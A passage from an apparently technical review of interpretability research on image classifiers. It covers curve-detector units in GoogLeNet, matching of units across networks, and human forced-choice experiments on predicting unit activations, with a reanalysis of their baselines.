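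This check could have revealed a second function too rare to appear among 800 photographs, for example through strong weights from units that respond to fur. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one, although they don't understand what many of the smaller weights do. The grids also slightly simplify the network, because GoogLeNet reduces the number of channels with a 1-by-1 convolution before applying the 5-by-5 one, and the analysis multiplies the two together as if there were no ReLU between them. In the next layer, units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve units as one would expect. The outgoing weights show which units receive the activation, but they aren't enough to show how much the class scores depend on it.

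*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports the most demanding check. The researchers set every weight of a replacement circuit by hand, following the procedure they had found in the trained network, in which edges combine into lines and simple curves, and these combine into full curves. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but setting them by hand was manageable because most of the units are rotated copies of one another. A vague or mistaken account of the procedure would have produced units with the wrong tuning. The hand-made units approximately matched GoogLeNet's own over a range of radii and orientations.

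That comparison used drawn curves. The replacement doesn't handle colour and texture as robustly as the trained units do, so the researchers evidently understood better how the network detects a clean arc than how it finds one in a cluttered photograph. Olah and colleagues also concede that all their arguments can't rule out the possibility that some other, rare stimulus makes the units fire.

### Curves that no single unit carried

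Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, investigated the gaps in the range of angles that the curve units cover. She trained a sparse autoencoder on the part of layer 3b that contains these units, then used the same drawn curves to test the directions it learned, each a mixture of several units. Some directions closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to curves at angles where no unit did, filling several of the gaps.

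One of the double-curve units split mainly into three directions, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third came from a flaw in the method. She trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many directions at once. As the penalty grew, the maximum activation of the double-curve direction fell and the maximum activations of the single-curve directions rose. This suggests that the unit holds two separate features in superposition, although the penalty itself tends to produce such splits. Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and presents examples without measuring how common they are.

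The finding doesn't invalidate the descriptions of the ten units. But it shows that even in the best-studied layer of the best-studied network, correct descriptions of every unit would miss some of the layer's curve features.

### The same unit in other networks

If curve detectors are a natural solution to vision, other networks should have them too. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues show examples from AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and a 50-layer ResNet. They also show examples from all four networks of a second family, which responds to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, as at the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes this family in detail. Its presence in all four networks is more surprising than that of curve detectors, because few people would have thought of such a feature in advance. But *Zoom In* doesn't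 report how many units the researchers searched to find the examples or how closely the tuning curves match across networks, and it calls its evidence "anecdotal".

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) computed matches between units instead of searching for them by eye. They ran the same images through two networks and resized the activation maps to a common grid. For every pair of units, one from each network, they then computed the Pearson correlation over all images and positions. The correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, whatever their scales, and 0 if they have no linear relation. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five most correlated units, which removes many accidental matches.

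The eight models included one classifier trained on ImageNet labels, a ResNet-50. Four others had learned from images without labels or from images with captions, and two of these were vision transformers. The remaining three were image generators. The comparison used 1,600 generated images, because a generator has activations only for images it makes. A generator unit counted as shared only if it had a match in each of the other networks under comparison. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers typically found around 50 shared concepts per dataset, among them object contours, heads, skin tone and the colour red.

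Fifty is small compared with the tens of thousands of neurons in ViT-Base, one of the transformers studied. But the method requires a match in every network, so it will miss any feature that even one network spreads over several units. It also didn't test whether the shared contour units prefer particular orientations, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that curve detectors recur.

A high correlation doesn't prove that two units respond to the same thing. Olah and colleagues warned that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies could correlate strongly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 image positions show dogs and 10 others show furry rugs. A unit that is on for all fur and a unit that is on only for dogs would have a correlation of 0.95. If 100 positions showed rugs instead of 10, the correlation would fall to 0.67. The correlation therefore depends on the probing dataset,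 as labels do. *Rosetta Neurons* contains a real case of this kind, in which matched units in two networks both fired where a dog's tongue would normally be, although no tongue was visible in the picture.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) applied the method to much larger networks. They matched vision transformers from three families (OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio) with image generators of similar size, using 50,000 generated images, and kept only pairs of units that were each other's best match. None of these transformers is an ImageNet classifier in the sense used so far, so the results apply to GoogLeNet or ResNet only by analogy.

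The number of matched units grew roughly as N to the power of 0.5 to 0.7, where N is the total number of neurons. A network with ten times as many neurons would have about three to five times as many matched units, so the share of units with matches would fall to between a third and a half of its previous value. Untrained networks produced almost no matches, so the procedure alone doesn't create them. The use of generated images is a possible weakness, but in a check on two of the transformers, they gave about 93% as many matches as real photographs, and the two sets of matches had an overlap of roughly 0.8.

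To explain the growth, Dravid and colleagues treat a network as having a limited budget for keeping features separate. They rank features by importance, with the r-th feature worth wᵣ ∝ r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. The score sᵣ measures how far feature r dominates the unit that represents it best. The network then solves

maximize Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up an already clean feature brings little benefit. At the optimum, the last bit of budget must be worth the same for every feature that receives any, which gives sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to a cutoff rank r₀ and zero beyond it. Adding up these scores shows that the budget grows as r₀^β, so r₀ grows only as N^(1/β). The observed exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. Since β isn't measured independently, the agreement with the counts is weak support for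 the theory.

The theory also predicts that in larger networks, matched units should respond more selectively to a single feature, while the rest should respond to a greater mix of features. Dravid and colleagues tested this on OpenCLIP by giving GPT-5.4, a commercial model that accepts images, the 20 images that activated each unit most strongly, along with the unit's activation maps. In larger networks, GPT-5.4 classified a larger share of matched units, and a smaller share of the others, as responding to a single feature. These judgements are based only on the strongest activations, so they are much weaker evidence than the sorted photographs for 3b:379. The shares fell when GPT-5.4 was given more images per unit, but the gap between the two groups remained.

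### From curves to cups, cars and cats

Success with curves is limited evidence about later layers, partly because Cammarata and colleagues chose a feature that they could draw and that was only a modest step beyond edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts exist. The ten units show that a label can fit a hidden unit over most of its range, but not how often this happens among GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units.

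The difficulties begin one layer later. Unit 4a:406 is closer to a detector of tilted circles than of curves, because in photographs it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. It looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with odd secondary responses at two other angles, and tuning curves from flat arcs would have given a precise but misleading description of it. Cammarata and colleagues say that deciding whether such a unit represents a shape or an object is a judgement call, and they place the transition from shapes to objects in this layer.

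In later layers, units start to respond to several things that have no shape in common. Olah and colleagues describe a car detector in layer 4c that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no single car detector, and the car feature is spread over several units that mostly respond to dogs. Unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization shows all three separately, so the unit isn't responding to a subtle resemblance between them.

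The methods are also harder to apply to more complex features. Drawing an arc requires only an angle and a radius, whereas a dog's head would require a three-dimensional model and choices about breed, pose and lighting. Olah and colleagues expect the study of weights to carry over more easily. But if two connected units each respond to five unrelated things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine separately.

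In the OpenCLIP networks, however, matched units appeared at many depths, with no consistent concentration in the early layers. If matched units are the cleaner ones, later layers also contain some clean units. But matching selects units, much as Cammarata and colleagues selected the ones they studied, and it selects a smaller share of them in larger networks.

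## Predicting GoogLeNet units from example images

Cammarata and colleagues spent months studying ten units. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues used a quicker test that works for any unit in GoogLeNet. They showed people images that excite a unit and asked which of two new photographs would also excite it. Earlier studies had asked people to predict a network's final decision rather than the activity of units inside it.

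### How a trial works

The first experiment covered 45 units. GoogLeNet has nine modules, each with four branches: filters of 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 pixels, and a pooling branch, which takes the maximum over small neighbourhoods before applying its filters. The researchers drew one channel at random from every branch of every module, 36 in all, and added nine channels from the pooling branches that looked especially easy to interpret. They measured a channel's activation as its average value over all positions before ReLU, so it could be negative.

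Each unit had two sets of reference images. The synthetic set contained nine feature visualizations that maximize the unit's activation and nine that minimize it. The researchers generated these with the method from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which includes a term that pushes the nine images to differ from one another. For the natural set, the researchers ranked the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set by activation and took nine from near each end of the ranking.

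In a trial, the participant sees the nine minimally activating images on the left, the nine maximally activating ones on the right, and two query photographs in the middle. One query comes from the 20 lowest-ranked photographs and the other from those ranked 91 to 110 from the top. To choose the query that also activates the unit strongly, the participant clicks a confidence rating beneath it, from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident). There is no time limit, and the correct answer appears after every trial.

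The queries were photographs even when the references were synthetic, because the network is used on photographs. A third condition had no references. Ten people who knew convolutional networks completed all three conditions, with different queries in each. To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers mixed in trials where one query was a copy of a reference image. Participants got only 2 of these 180 trials wrong.

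Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easier with nearly every design choice, because they wanted an upper bound on how much the images can help.

### Photographs did better than synthetic images

With synthetic references, participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials (the margins are two standard errors), far above the 50% expected from guessing. Without references, they did little better than guessing. But with photographs as references, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they chose correctly in 92 ± 2% of trials. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster when they were right.

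Accuracy in a two-choice test looks higher than it is, because guesses are right half the time. Suppose a person knows the answer in a share k of trials and guesses in the rest. The accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1

On this simple model, participants knew the answer in 64% of trials with synthetic images and in 84% with photographs.

A second experiment used 80 units, all drawn at random from five of the nine modules. Thirteen of its 23 participants were lay people, and the researchers described a strongly activating image to them as a "favorite image" of a computer program. This experiment also varied how many references people saw.

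| Experiment | References in each trial | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: 10 people, 45 units | 9 maximal, 9 minimal | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| II: 23 people, 80 units | 9 maximal, 9 minimal | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| II: 23 people, 80 units | 1 maximal | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

(The paper's results section gives 64% instead of 65% for the single synthetic image.) Many publications present a unit with a single image, but under the same model, people got the answer from a single synthetic image in only about 30% of trials. More reference images helped in both conditions, but much more with photographs.

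The first two rows use the same layout, and the score for photographs hardly changes between them, but the score for synthetic images drops by ten points. Borowski and colleagues call the second experiment a replication, but it reproduced only the ranking, not the size of the gap. The hand-picked units in the first experiment can explain only part of the drop. Even if participants had got all nine of those units right, they would still have averaged 77.5% on the other 36. The lay participants probably don't explain the rest, since their accuracy didn't differ significantly from the experts' (p = 0.44), although with groups of 13 and 10 only a large difference would have been detectable.

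Hand-picking units made little difference, although sceptics had long suspected that published feature visualizations show unusually clear units. In the first experiment, accuracy was slightly higher for the hand-picked units. The difference wasn't significant for synthetic images (p = 0.18) or photographs (p = 0.59) separately, but it was when the researchers pooled the two conditions (p = 0.035), so there may be a small effect. With photographs, people already scored close to the maximum, so easier units could raise accuracy only a little.

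Units showed no clear trend in difficulty with depth, though the first module, 3a, and the last, 5b, seemed slightly harder than the rest. The researchers had expected the early layers to be easy with synthetic images. One 3a unit appears to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes, which is obvious from its photographs, but the lines in its synthetic images seem to run in random directions. The researchers suspect that this was caused by the term that forces the images to differ, along with settings that weren't tuned for each layer. Polysemantic units are more common in the late layers, yet people predicted most late units about as well as early ones. Evidently the test doesn't penalize a unit for responding to several things, as long as the reference images show them.

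Results for individual units sometimes went against the average. For one unit in module 4d, four of the ten participants were right with synthetic images and nine with photographs. For one unit in 5b, nine were right with synthetic images and four with photographs. Ten answers per unit is very little data, but someone trying to understand a particular unit has good reason to look at both kinds of image.

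The synthetic images also excited the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. To remove this difference, the researchers stopped the search as soon as an image matched the photographs' activation. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognizable features. An image can therefore excite a unit as strongly as its top photographs do and still be useless as an explanation.

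### What a correct choice requires

Borowski and colleagues describe the task as simply judging which query image looks more like the images on the right. A participant can do that without forming any idea of what the unit responds to. Some participants also chose a query image because the other one clearly resembled the minimally activating images.

The invented dog-and-carpet unit would pass easily without anyone learning that it also responds to carpets. The monarch unit that Gale and colleagues examined in AlexNet would probably pass too, so an accuracy of 92% is compatible with all their findings.

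All the photographs used for a unit in the first experiment came from the 110 highest-ranked and 110 lowest-ranked of 50,000, which is less than 0.5% of the ranking. A high score shows that people can tell the two ends apart, but it is no evidence of how well they would do with photographs from the middle.

The low end is also an odd place to look for a comparison. After ReLU, the next layer can't distinguish a position where the unit was strongly negative from one where it was slightly negative. A photograph with a moderate positive activation would be a more relevant alternative to the strong one, and a much harder one. (Later studies extended the test to nine networks and to harder queries, and a control experiment followed in 2026.)

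Because the task is so easy, low scores are more informative than high ones. If people can't separate a unit's top photographs from its bottom ones, the explanation has failed a minimal test.

### Do synthetic images isolate the cause?

The usual argument for synthetic images, made in *Feature Visualization*, is that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". For example, photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include the rest of the face, but gradient ascent doesn't favor drawing a face around the eyes if the face adds nothing to the activation.

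According to the same essay, this advantage weakens when a researcher regularizes the search more strongly to make the images realistic, because correlated content is then more likely to come back in. One image may also show only part of what a unit responds to. The first visualization of unit 143 in module 4a looked like the top of a dog's head. Further synthetic images, made with the term that forces variety, included some without eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur. Photographs then broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

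The forced-choice test can't settle the argument, because participants can answer correctly using content that is only correlated with what the unit responds to. If a unit responds only to eyes, participants who see whole dogs in the reference images can still pick the query image with a dog in it. In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore tested whether people could predict how changing a photograph would affect a unit's activation (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*).

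Zimmermann and colleagues first repeated the old test online to see whether paid crowd workers would give similar results. They recruited 260 people for nine of the original units, one from the 3-by-3 branch of each module. Accuracy was 84 ± 3% with photographs and 65 ± 3% with synthetic images. Photographs again helped more, but the first experiment's 82% for synthetic images now looks like the high end of what to expect.

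### Covering part of the photograph

The new test used 18 of the 45 units, two from each module. For each unit, the researchers took one of the 20 photographs that activated it most, out of about 600,000. They covered part of it with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath, and tried every possible position. They kept the versions with the lowest and highest activation. Participants saw both next to the original and had to choose the one that activated the unit more.

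The square rarely disrupted the network's overall classification. In 97.8% of the photographs, the network's five top-ranked categories still overlapped with those for the uncovered original.

Each of the five conditions had 50 crowd workers. One group saw nine synthetic reference images, another saw nine photographs, and a third saw five photographs and four synthetic images. A fourth group saw photographs that were blurred everywhere except in the patch that affected the unit most. The last group saw no reference images. Two of the researchers also took the test in every condition to estimate the best that people could do.

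| References | Crowd workers | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Photographs | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Both | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| Blurred photographs | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

People did better with references than without, but the kind of reference made no difference. Under the guessing model above, crowd workers knew the answer in 20% of trials without references and 34% with synthetic images. The workers don't seem to have been careless, since they took longer when they had references to study, and the researchers themselves scored only a little higher.

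Some simple rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well. Choosing the version in which less of the main object was covered was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the one in which the square hid the less varied patch of pixels. A rule based on a model of where people look was right 61% of the time. Choosing the square farther from the centre was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The main-object rule relied on three researchers' judgements of what that object was, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that it would have reached about 70% using their majority vote. That is higher than any group of crowd workers scored, although combining three people's judgements gives the rule an advantage over participants who each worked alone.

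The data thus don't support the claim that synthetic images convey causes better than photographs do. They don't entirely refute it either, because the error margins are wide enough that a real difference of about five points in either direction could have gone unnoticed. People also scored only 66% with the blurred photographs, even though those references pointed directly to the patch that mattered. Perhaps the task is hard for reasons that have little to do with the references, which would hide differences between good and bad ones.

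The square is also too large to test the example that motivates the argument for synthetic images, which is distinguishing an eye from a whole face. Its sides are 40% as long as the image's, so it covers about 16% of the area, enough to hide a dog's eyes and much of its face. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed size and shape limits how precisely they could cover the part that drives the unit. They tested whether people can find the important region of a photograph, and synthetic images were no better than photographs for that task.

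There are signs that people also read the synthetic images differently from one another. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of participants with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.33 among people who saw photographs, 0.28 among those who saw no reference images, and 0.14 among those who saw synthetic images. The researchers suggest that photographs are more familiar and so lead people to rely on the same cues. This fits with the earlier study, in which participants rated how well the synthetic images for three units explained the units' top photographs. Their ratings varied widely, and the average was close to neutral.

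Accuracy varied more between units than between kinds of reference. One unit in module 5a, which seems to respond to yellow and black, was easy to predict in every condition. For most units, people were near or just above chance, and for one in 3b they were clearly below it. People also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. Some of the errors therefore came from pairs whose effects were similar, even though the researchers had placed the squares to make the difference as large as possible.

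## Human tests of units in nine networks

Borowski and colleagues tested only GoogLeNet. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the same forced-choice test on units from nine networks to find out whether people can predict the units of newer and larger networks more easily. There were two reasons to expect this. Networks trained on more images make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features people also use. A larger network also has more units for its features, so it may need less superposition.

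### The networks and their units

The nine networks differ in size, design, training data and training method. They range in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their designs include the very deep DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50 (a ResNet-50 with more channels per layer), and two networks made of quite different blocks, ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B. To vary the training data, the researchers included two versions each of ResNet-50 and ViT-B, one trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and the other on 400 million captioned images by a method called CLIP. The ninth network is a "robust" ResNet-50, trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool a network.

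Few of these comparisons isolate a single cause. The CLIP networks, for example, were trained on about 400 times as many images, but also on a different task, matching images to captions instead of naming categories.

For each network, the researchers selected 84 units by repeatedly picking a layer at random, with every layer equally likely, and then a random unit within it. Convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers, so drawing evenly from all units would have selected mostly units from those layers. Because the researchers sampled by layer, a network's average score describes its typical layer better than its typical unit.

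The samples also contain different kinds of units. In most of the convolutional networks, the sampled units came from convolution layers, normalization layers and the outputs of residual blocks. In GoogLeNet they came only from the last layers of each module, and in the ViTs only from the small fully connected networks. This may have favoured GoogLeNet, since *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a later automated study by the same group, found that normalization layers mostly score lower than convolution layers.

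The photographs came from even closer to the extremes of the activation ranking than in the original test. Zimmermann and colleagues ranked ImageNet's training photographs by activation, took reference images from the top 180 and queries from the next 20, then did the same at the bottom. The photographs in a trial therefore came from a pool of at most 400 out of about 1.28 million, or 0.03%. Three people answered each of a unit's ten trials, giving 30 answers per unit.

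The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each did 40 real trials and 5 with an obvious answer, so every combination of a network and a kind of reference image needed 84 × 30 / 40 = 63 workers. The researchers excluded the answers of anyone who got more than one of the obvious trials wrong, finished in under 135 seconds, or chose the same screen position more than 90% of the time.

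The researchers collected 133,310 answers and kept 76,000. Of the 57,310 they rejected, 10,570 failed only because the worker had already taken part. The often-quoted figure of more than 130,000 responses includes these rejected answers. The researchers released the accepted and rejected answers as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), or IMI, which records each person's choice, confidence and reaction time along with the images shown. The final version covers 767 units, slightly more than 84 for each of the nine networks, possibly because a later experiment replaced some of the units.

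Feature visualizations needed more preparation, because settings that work for GoogLeNet often fail for other networks, and the best setting can differ even between two units in the same layer. The researchers ran each search for at least 2,500 steps and stopped when the gradients no longer shrank. For each unit, they then looked for the highest variety setting at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as much as any photograph did. A batch took 2 to 90 minutes on a graphics processor.

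This rule treats all networks alike, but the most varied images may not be the clearest. Borowski and colleagues had suspected that the variety term made the images worse for one early GoogLeNet unit.

The ViTs had no synthetic condition because the usual method produced incoherent pictures for them. A published alternative produced intelligible ones, but only with a step that adds large-scale noise, which Zimmermann and colleagues regarded as little more than a random search for images that excite a unit.

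### About 80% for every network

With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine networks. Zimmermann and colleagues charted each network's score without printing the values, but Colin and colleagues later quoted two of them, 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. People scored lower with synthetic images on every network where these were tested.

The last two columns of the table give rank correlations, which are 1 if two orderings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The first column compares a layer's average score with its depth in the network. The second compares the units' scores for one kind of reference image with their scores for the other. A dagger marks statistically significant correlations.

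| Network | Photographs | Synthetic images | Score and depth | Photographs and synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | about 80% | lower | 0.28 | 0.37† |
| DenseNet-201 | about 80% | lower | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | lower | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | about 80% | lower, but above all others except GoogLeNet | 0.09 | 0.27† |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | about 80% | lower | 0.39† | 0.11 |
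| WideResNet-50 | about 80% | lower | −0.16 | 0.46† |
| ViT-B | 80% | not made | 0.26 | – |
| CLIP ViT-B | about 80% | not made | 0.64† | – |
| ConvNeXt-B | about 80% | lower | −0.09 | 0.31† |

Most differences between networks in the photograph column were not significant. Zimmermann and colleagues had decided in advance that only a gap of at least 10 percentage points would matter in practice, and chose the number of units accordingly. In their pilot study, unit scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points. If scores in the main study vary as much, each network's average over 84 units has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the difference between two networks has a margin of about 4.5 points. The study could therefore have missed a small benefit from scale, but probably not a benefit of 10 points.

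The researchers found no sign that people could predict units' responses better in newer or more accurate networks. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, scored lower than the oldest, GoogLeNet. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from roughly 60% to 85% and had no visible relation to how well people predicted their units' responses from photographs. With synthetic images, the more accurate networks tended to score lower. The results were much the same when the researchers ordered the networks by how closely their decisions resembled people's. Nine networks is a small sample for detecting such trends, and the group called these averages "noisy" in a later study that extended the comparison to 835 networks.

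How well people could predict a unit varied far more within a network than between networks. Each unit has only 30 answers, so an estimate of 80% accuracy has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. This makes the dataset better for studying many units together than for judging one.

The researchers looked for properties that might explain the differences. They expected units to be easier if their activation was concentrated in one part of the image, but found no reliable relationship. They also expected units that fire rarely to be easier, but concluded that this made no meaningful difference. In their data, however, the share of images for which a channel is inactive everywhere correlated positively with its score in eight of the nine networks. The correlation was between 0.29 and 0.40 in DenseNet, the robust ResNet and the CLIP ResNet, which is unlikely to be chance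 in any one of them. Rare firing may help somewhat, but it is far from enough to pick out the predictable units.

### Robust training and depth

The clearest difference between networks was that people predicted the units of the robust ResNet-50 from synthetic images substantially better than those of the ordinary ResNet-50. Training a network to resist adversarial examples makes gradient ascent less likely to produce noise, so its visualizations should be more coherent. Even for the robust network, photographs helped people far more than synthetic images did.

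A unit's score with synthetic images therefore depends partly on how well gradient ascent works on its network. The weak correlations in the last column of the table also suggest this. In DenseNet and two of the ResNets, a unit's score with photographs barely predicted its score with synthetic images.

People also had little sense of when a synthetic image had helped them. Their high-confidence answers were more often correct in almost all networks when they saw photographs, but in at most two networks when they saw synthetic images.

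A layer's depth had little effect on its score in the networks trained only on ImageNet, as in the earlier GoogLeNet results. In the two CLIP networks, later layers scored higher. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret at the expense of early ones. The pattern is much stronger in the CLIP ViT than in the CLIP ResNet, and CLIP's different training task could also explain it.

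### Queries from further down the ranking

In the tests so far, both the reference images and the queries produced extreme activations in the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with the same references but less extreme queries, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of each unit's activations. If people had learned from the references what the unit responds to in general, they should still have been able to tell these queries apart.

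Accuracy with photographs fell sharply at the 99th percentile and further at the 95th and 85th. The researchers again published these scores only as a chart. With synthetic references, accuracy on ResNet-50 dropped almost to chance on harder queries, although the paper's text and chart are inconsistent about whether these came from the 99th or the 95th percentile. Nearly every unit became harder to predict. The increase in difficulty had little relation to a unit's score in the easy test, so a unit with very clear top photographs may be no more predictable than others in its middle range.

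In a ranking of 1.28 million photographs, the 99th percentile lies about 12,800 places from the top, while the easy queries lay fewer than 200 places from it. Zimmermann and colleagues call the 99th percentile only slightly harder, which is true in the sense that 99% of photographs still rank lower. Yet explanations built from a unit's top few hundred photographs evidently stop being much use well before the end of the top 1%.

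Because of an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units in this experiment were the same at every level of difficulty. The researchers checked those 63 separately and found the same fall.

The researchers also considered whether the harder test was fair. If a unit behaved differently for its most strongly activating images than for the rest, those images would be poor references for judging moderate activations. The distribution of the unit's activations should then have separate humps. They plotted the activations of 15 random units and found a single hump with a smooth tail in each, so they expect strong and moderate activations to reflect similar behaviour.

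That check has two weaknesses. The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, while the harder test used two ResNets. A smooth tail can also include a second kind of image. If the invented dog-and-carpet unit gave values from 3 to 12 for dogs and from 2 to 6 for carpets, the two groups would overlap, and a few thousand carpets among a million photographs would not produce a visible bump.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows how well a person who understood a unit perfectly would have done. If a unit is active for only one photograph in ten, a query from the 85th percentile doesn't activate it, and the participant has to judge which of two images leaves it further below zero. A description of what excites the unit wouldn't help with that. This problem mostly disappears at the 99th percentile, where the stronger query would activate the same unit. Even there, some of the errors may come from details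 that people can't see, like the tiny changes in angle that affected the curve detectors.

### A test with the useful images removed

In 2026, Colin and colleagues raised a more basic problem with the test. A participant can use the nine minimally activating photographs to rule out one of the queries. In their example, these photographs show corn, so a participant can reject the query with corn in it even though the maximally activating photographs have no obvious theme. The participant then answers correctly without learning anything about what excites the unit.

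Borowski and colleagues had noticed some participants doing this. To measure how much it helps, Colin and colleagues replaced the maximally activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking (place 25,000 of 50,000), which should contain almost no information about the unit. They kept the minimally activating references. If the test measured only whether people understand what activates a unit, accuracy should have been 50%.

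On ResNet-50 it was 60.0% (published 95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%), over 2,480 trials with 62 participants. On ViT-B/32 it was 53.6% (published 95% confidence interval 51.3% to 55.9%), over 1,840 trials with 46 participants.

Elimination is the most likely cause of the surplus. The queries alone probably don't explain it, because people in the original GoogLeNet experiment did little better than guessing when they had no references. Colin and colleagues don't establish why elimination works better on ResNet-50, but it may be because the photographs at the bottom of a ResNet unit's ranking more often share a subject, as the photographs of corn did.

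The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat every answer as independent, although many answers concern the same unit. If the control used about 80 units and their scores varied as much as in the 2023 pilot, the margins would be about 3 points instead of 2. ResNet-50 would still be far above chance, but the interval for ViT-B/32 would barely exclude chance.

### How the ranking reverses

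In the 2023 scores, ResNet-50 leads by 83% to 80%. Colin and colleagues argue that each score should be compared with what people achieve on the same network without useful references. Subtracting the control scores gives

ResNet-50: 83 − 60.0 = 23.0 points

ViT-B/32: 80 − 53.6 = 26.4 points

so the ViT moves ahead. The paper gives its lead over the baseline as 27 points, while plain subtraction gives about 26. The difference may come from rounding, since a score of 80.4%, for example, would round to 80% and lie 26.8 points above the baseline.

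Subtraction is only one way to make the correction, however. It gives a network with a high baseline less room to improve, because ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its control and ViT-B/32 could gain 46.4. The guessing model used earlier for the GoogLeNet scores takes this into account. Let b be the share of trials that people get right without useful references, and k the share in which the useful references tell them the answer. In the remaining trials they fall back on elimination and guessing, so the accuracy a is

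a = k + (1 − k) · b, which gives k = (a − b) / (1 − b)

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 test (a) | 83% | 80% |
| Score in the control (b) | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference (a − b) | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| k if b were 50% for both | 66% | 60% |
| k with the measured b | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Under this model the two networks are almost equal, with ResNet-50 very slightly ahead. The model assumes that elimination works equally well whether or not the useful references help, which nobody has tested. People may also rely on elimination more in the control, where the other references are useless, than in the real test. If so, both corrections subtract too much.

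Sampling error is also too large to tell which network ranks higher. The margin for a difference between two networks is about 4.5 points, which exceeds ResNet-50's original lead of 3 points. ViT-B/32's lead of 3.4 points after the control has a margin of at least 5 points, because it rests on four measured scores instead of two. The control shows that raw accuracy isn't a fair way to compare these networks, but it doesn't show that ViT-B/32 has the more interpretable units.

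### Which conclusions survive

The claim that the newest networks are less interpretable than GoogLeNet is the most open to doubt, because it depends on small differences in raw scores. Colin and colleagues ran the control on only two of the nine networks, and neither was GoogLeNet. Those two baselines differed by 6.4 points, so baselines for the other seven could easily change the ranking, in which every network scores about 80%. Colin and colleagues dropped the forced choice when they compared six transformers.

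The finding that scale brings no large benefit is better supported. ConvNeXt scored below GoogLeNet, so it could be 10 points better after baselines are subtracted only if GoogLeNet's baseline were more than 10 points higher than ConvNeXt's. That is possible, but the gap would have to be bigger than the one between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. A smaller benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The depth trend in the CLIP networks is also uncertain, because elimination might work better in some layers than in others.

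The control strengthens the case that people learn something from the top photographs. Replacing the uninformative photographs with the top ones raised accuracy by 23 and 26 points. This gain measures the value of the top photographs more directly than a comparison with 50% does.

The advantage of photographs over synthetic images is probably real too, although elimination may have exaggerated it. A participant can recognize corn more easily in nine minimally activating photographs than in nine synthetic images. In one condition of the second GoogLeNet experiment, participants saw a single maximally activating image and no minimally activating ones, so they couldn't use elimination. Photographs still led by 8 points, compared with 19 points when participants saw nine maximally and nine minimally activating images. Elimination and the extra maximally activating images may each explain part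 of the larger gap.

Part of the drop in scores on harder queries may come from people being less able to use elimination, because less extreme queries from the bottom of the ranking look less like the minimally activating references. If so, the scores in the easy test were too high to begin with. Either way, people who had seen the photographs that most activate a ResNet unit were much worse at predicting its response to photographs that activate it less.

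## Automatic interpretability scores for hundreds of networks

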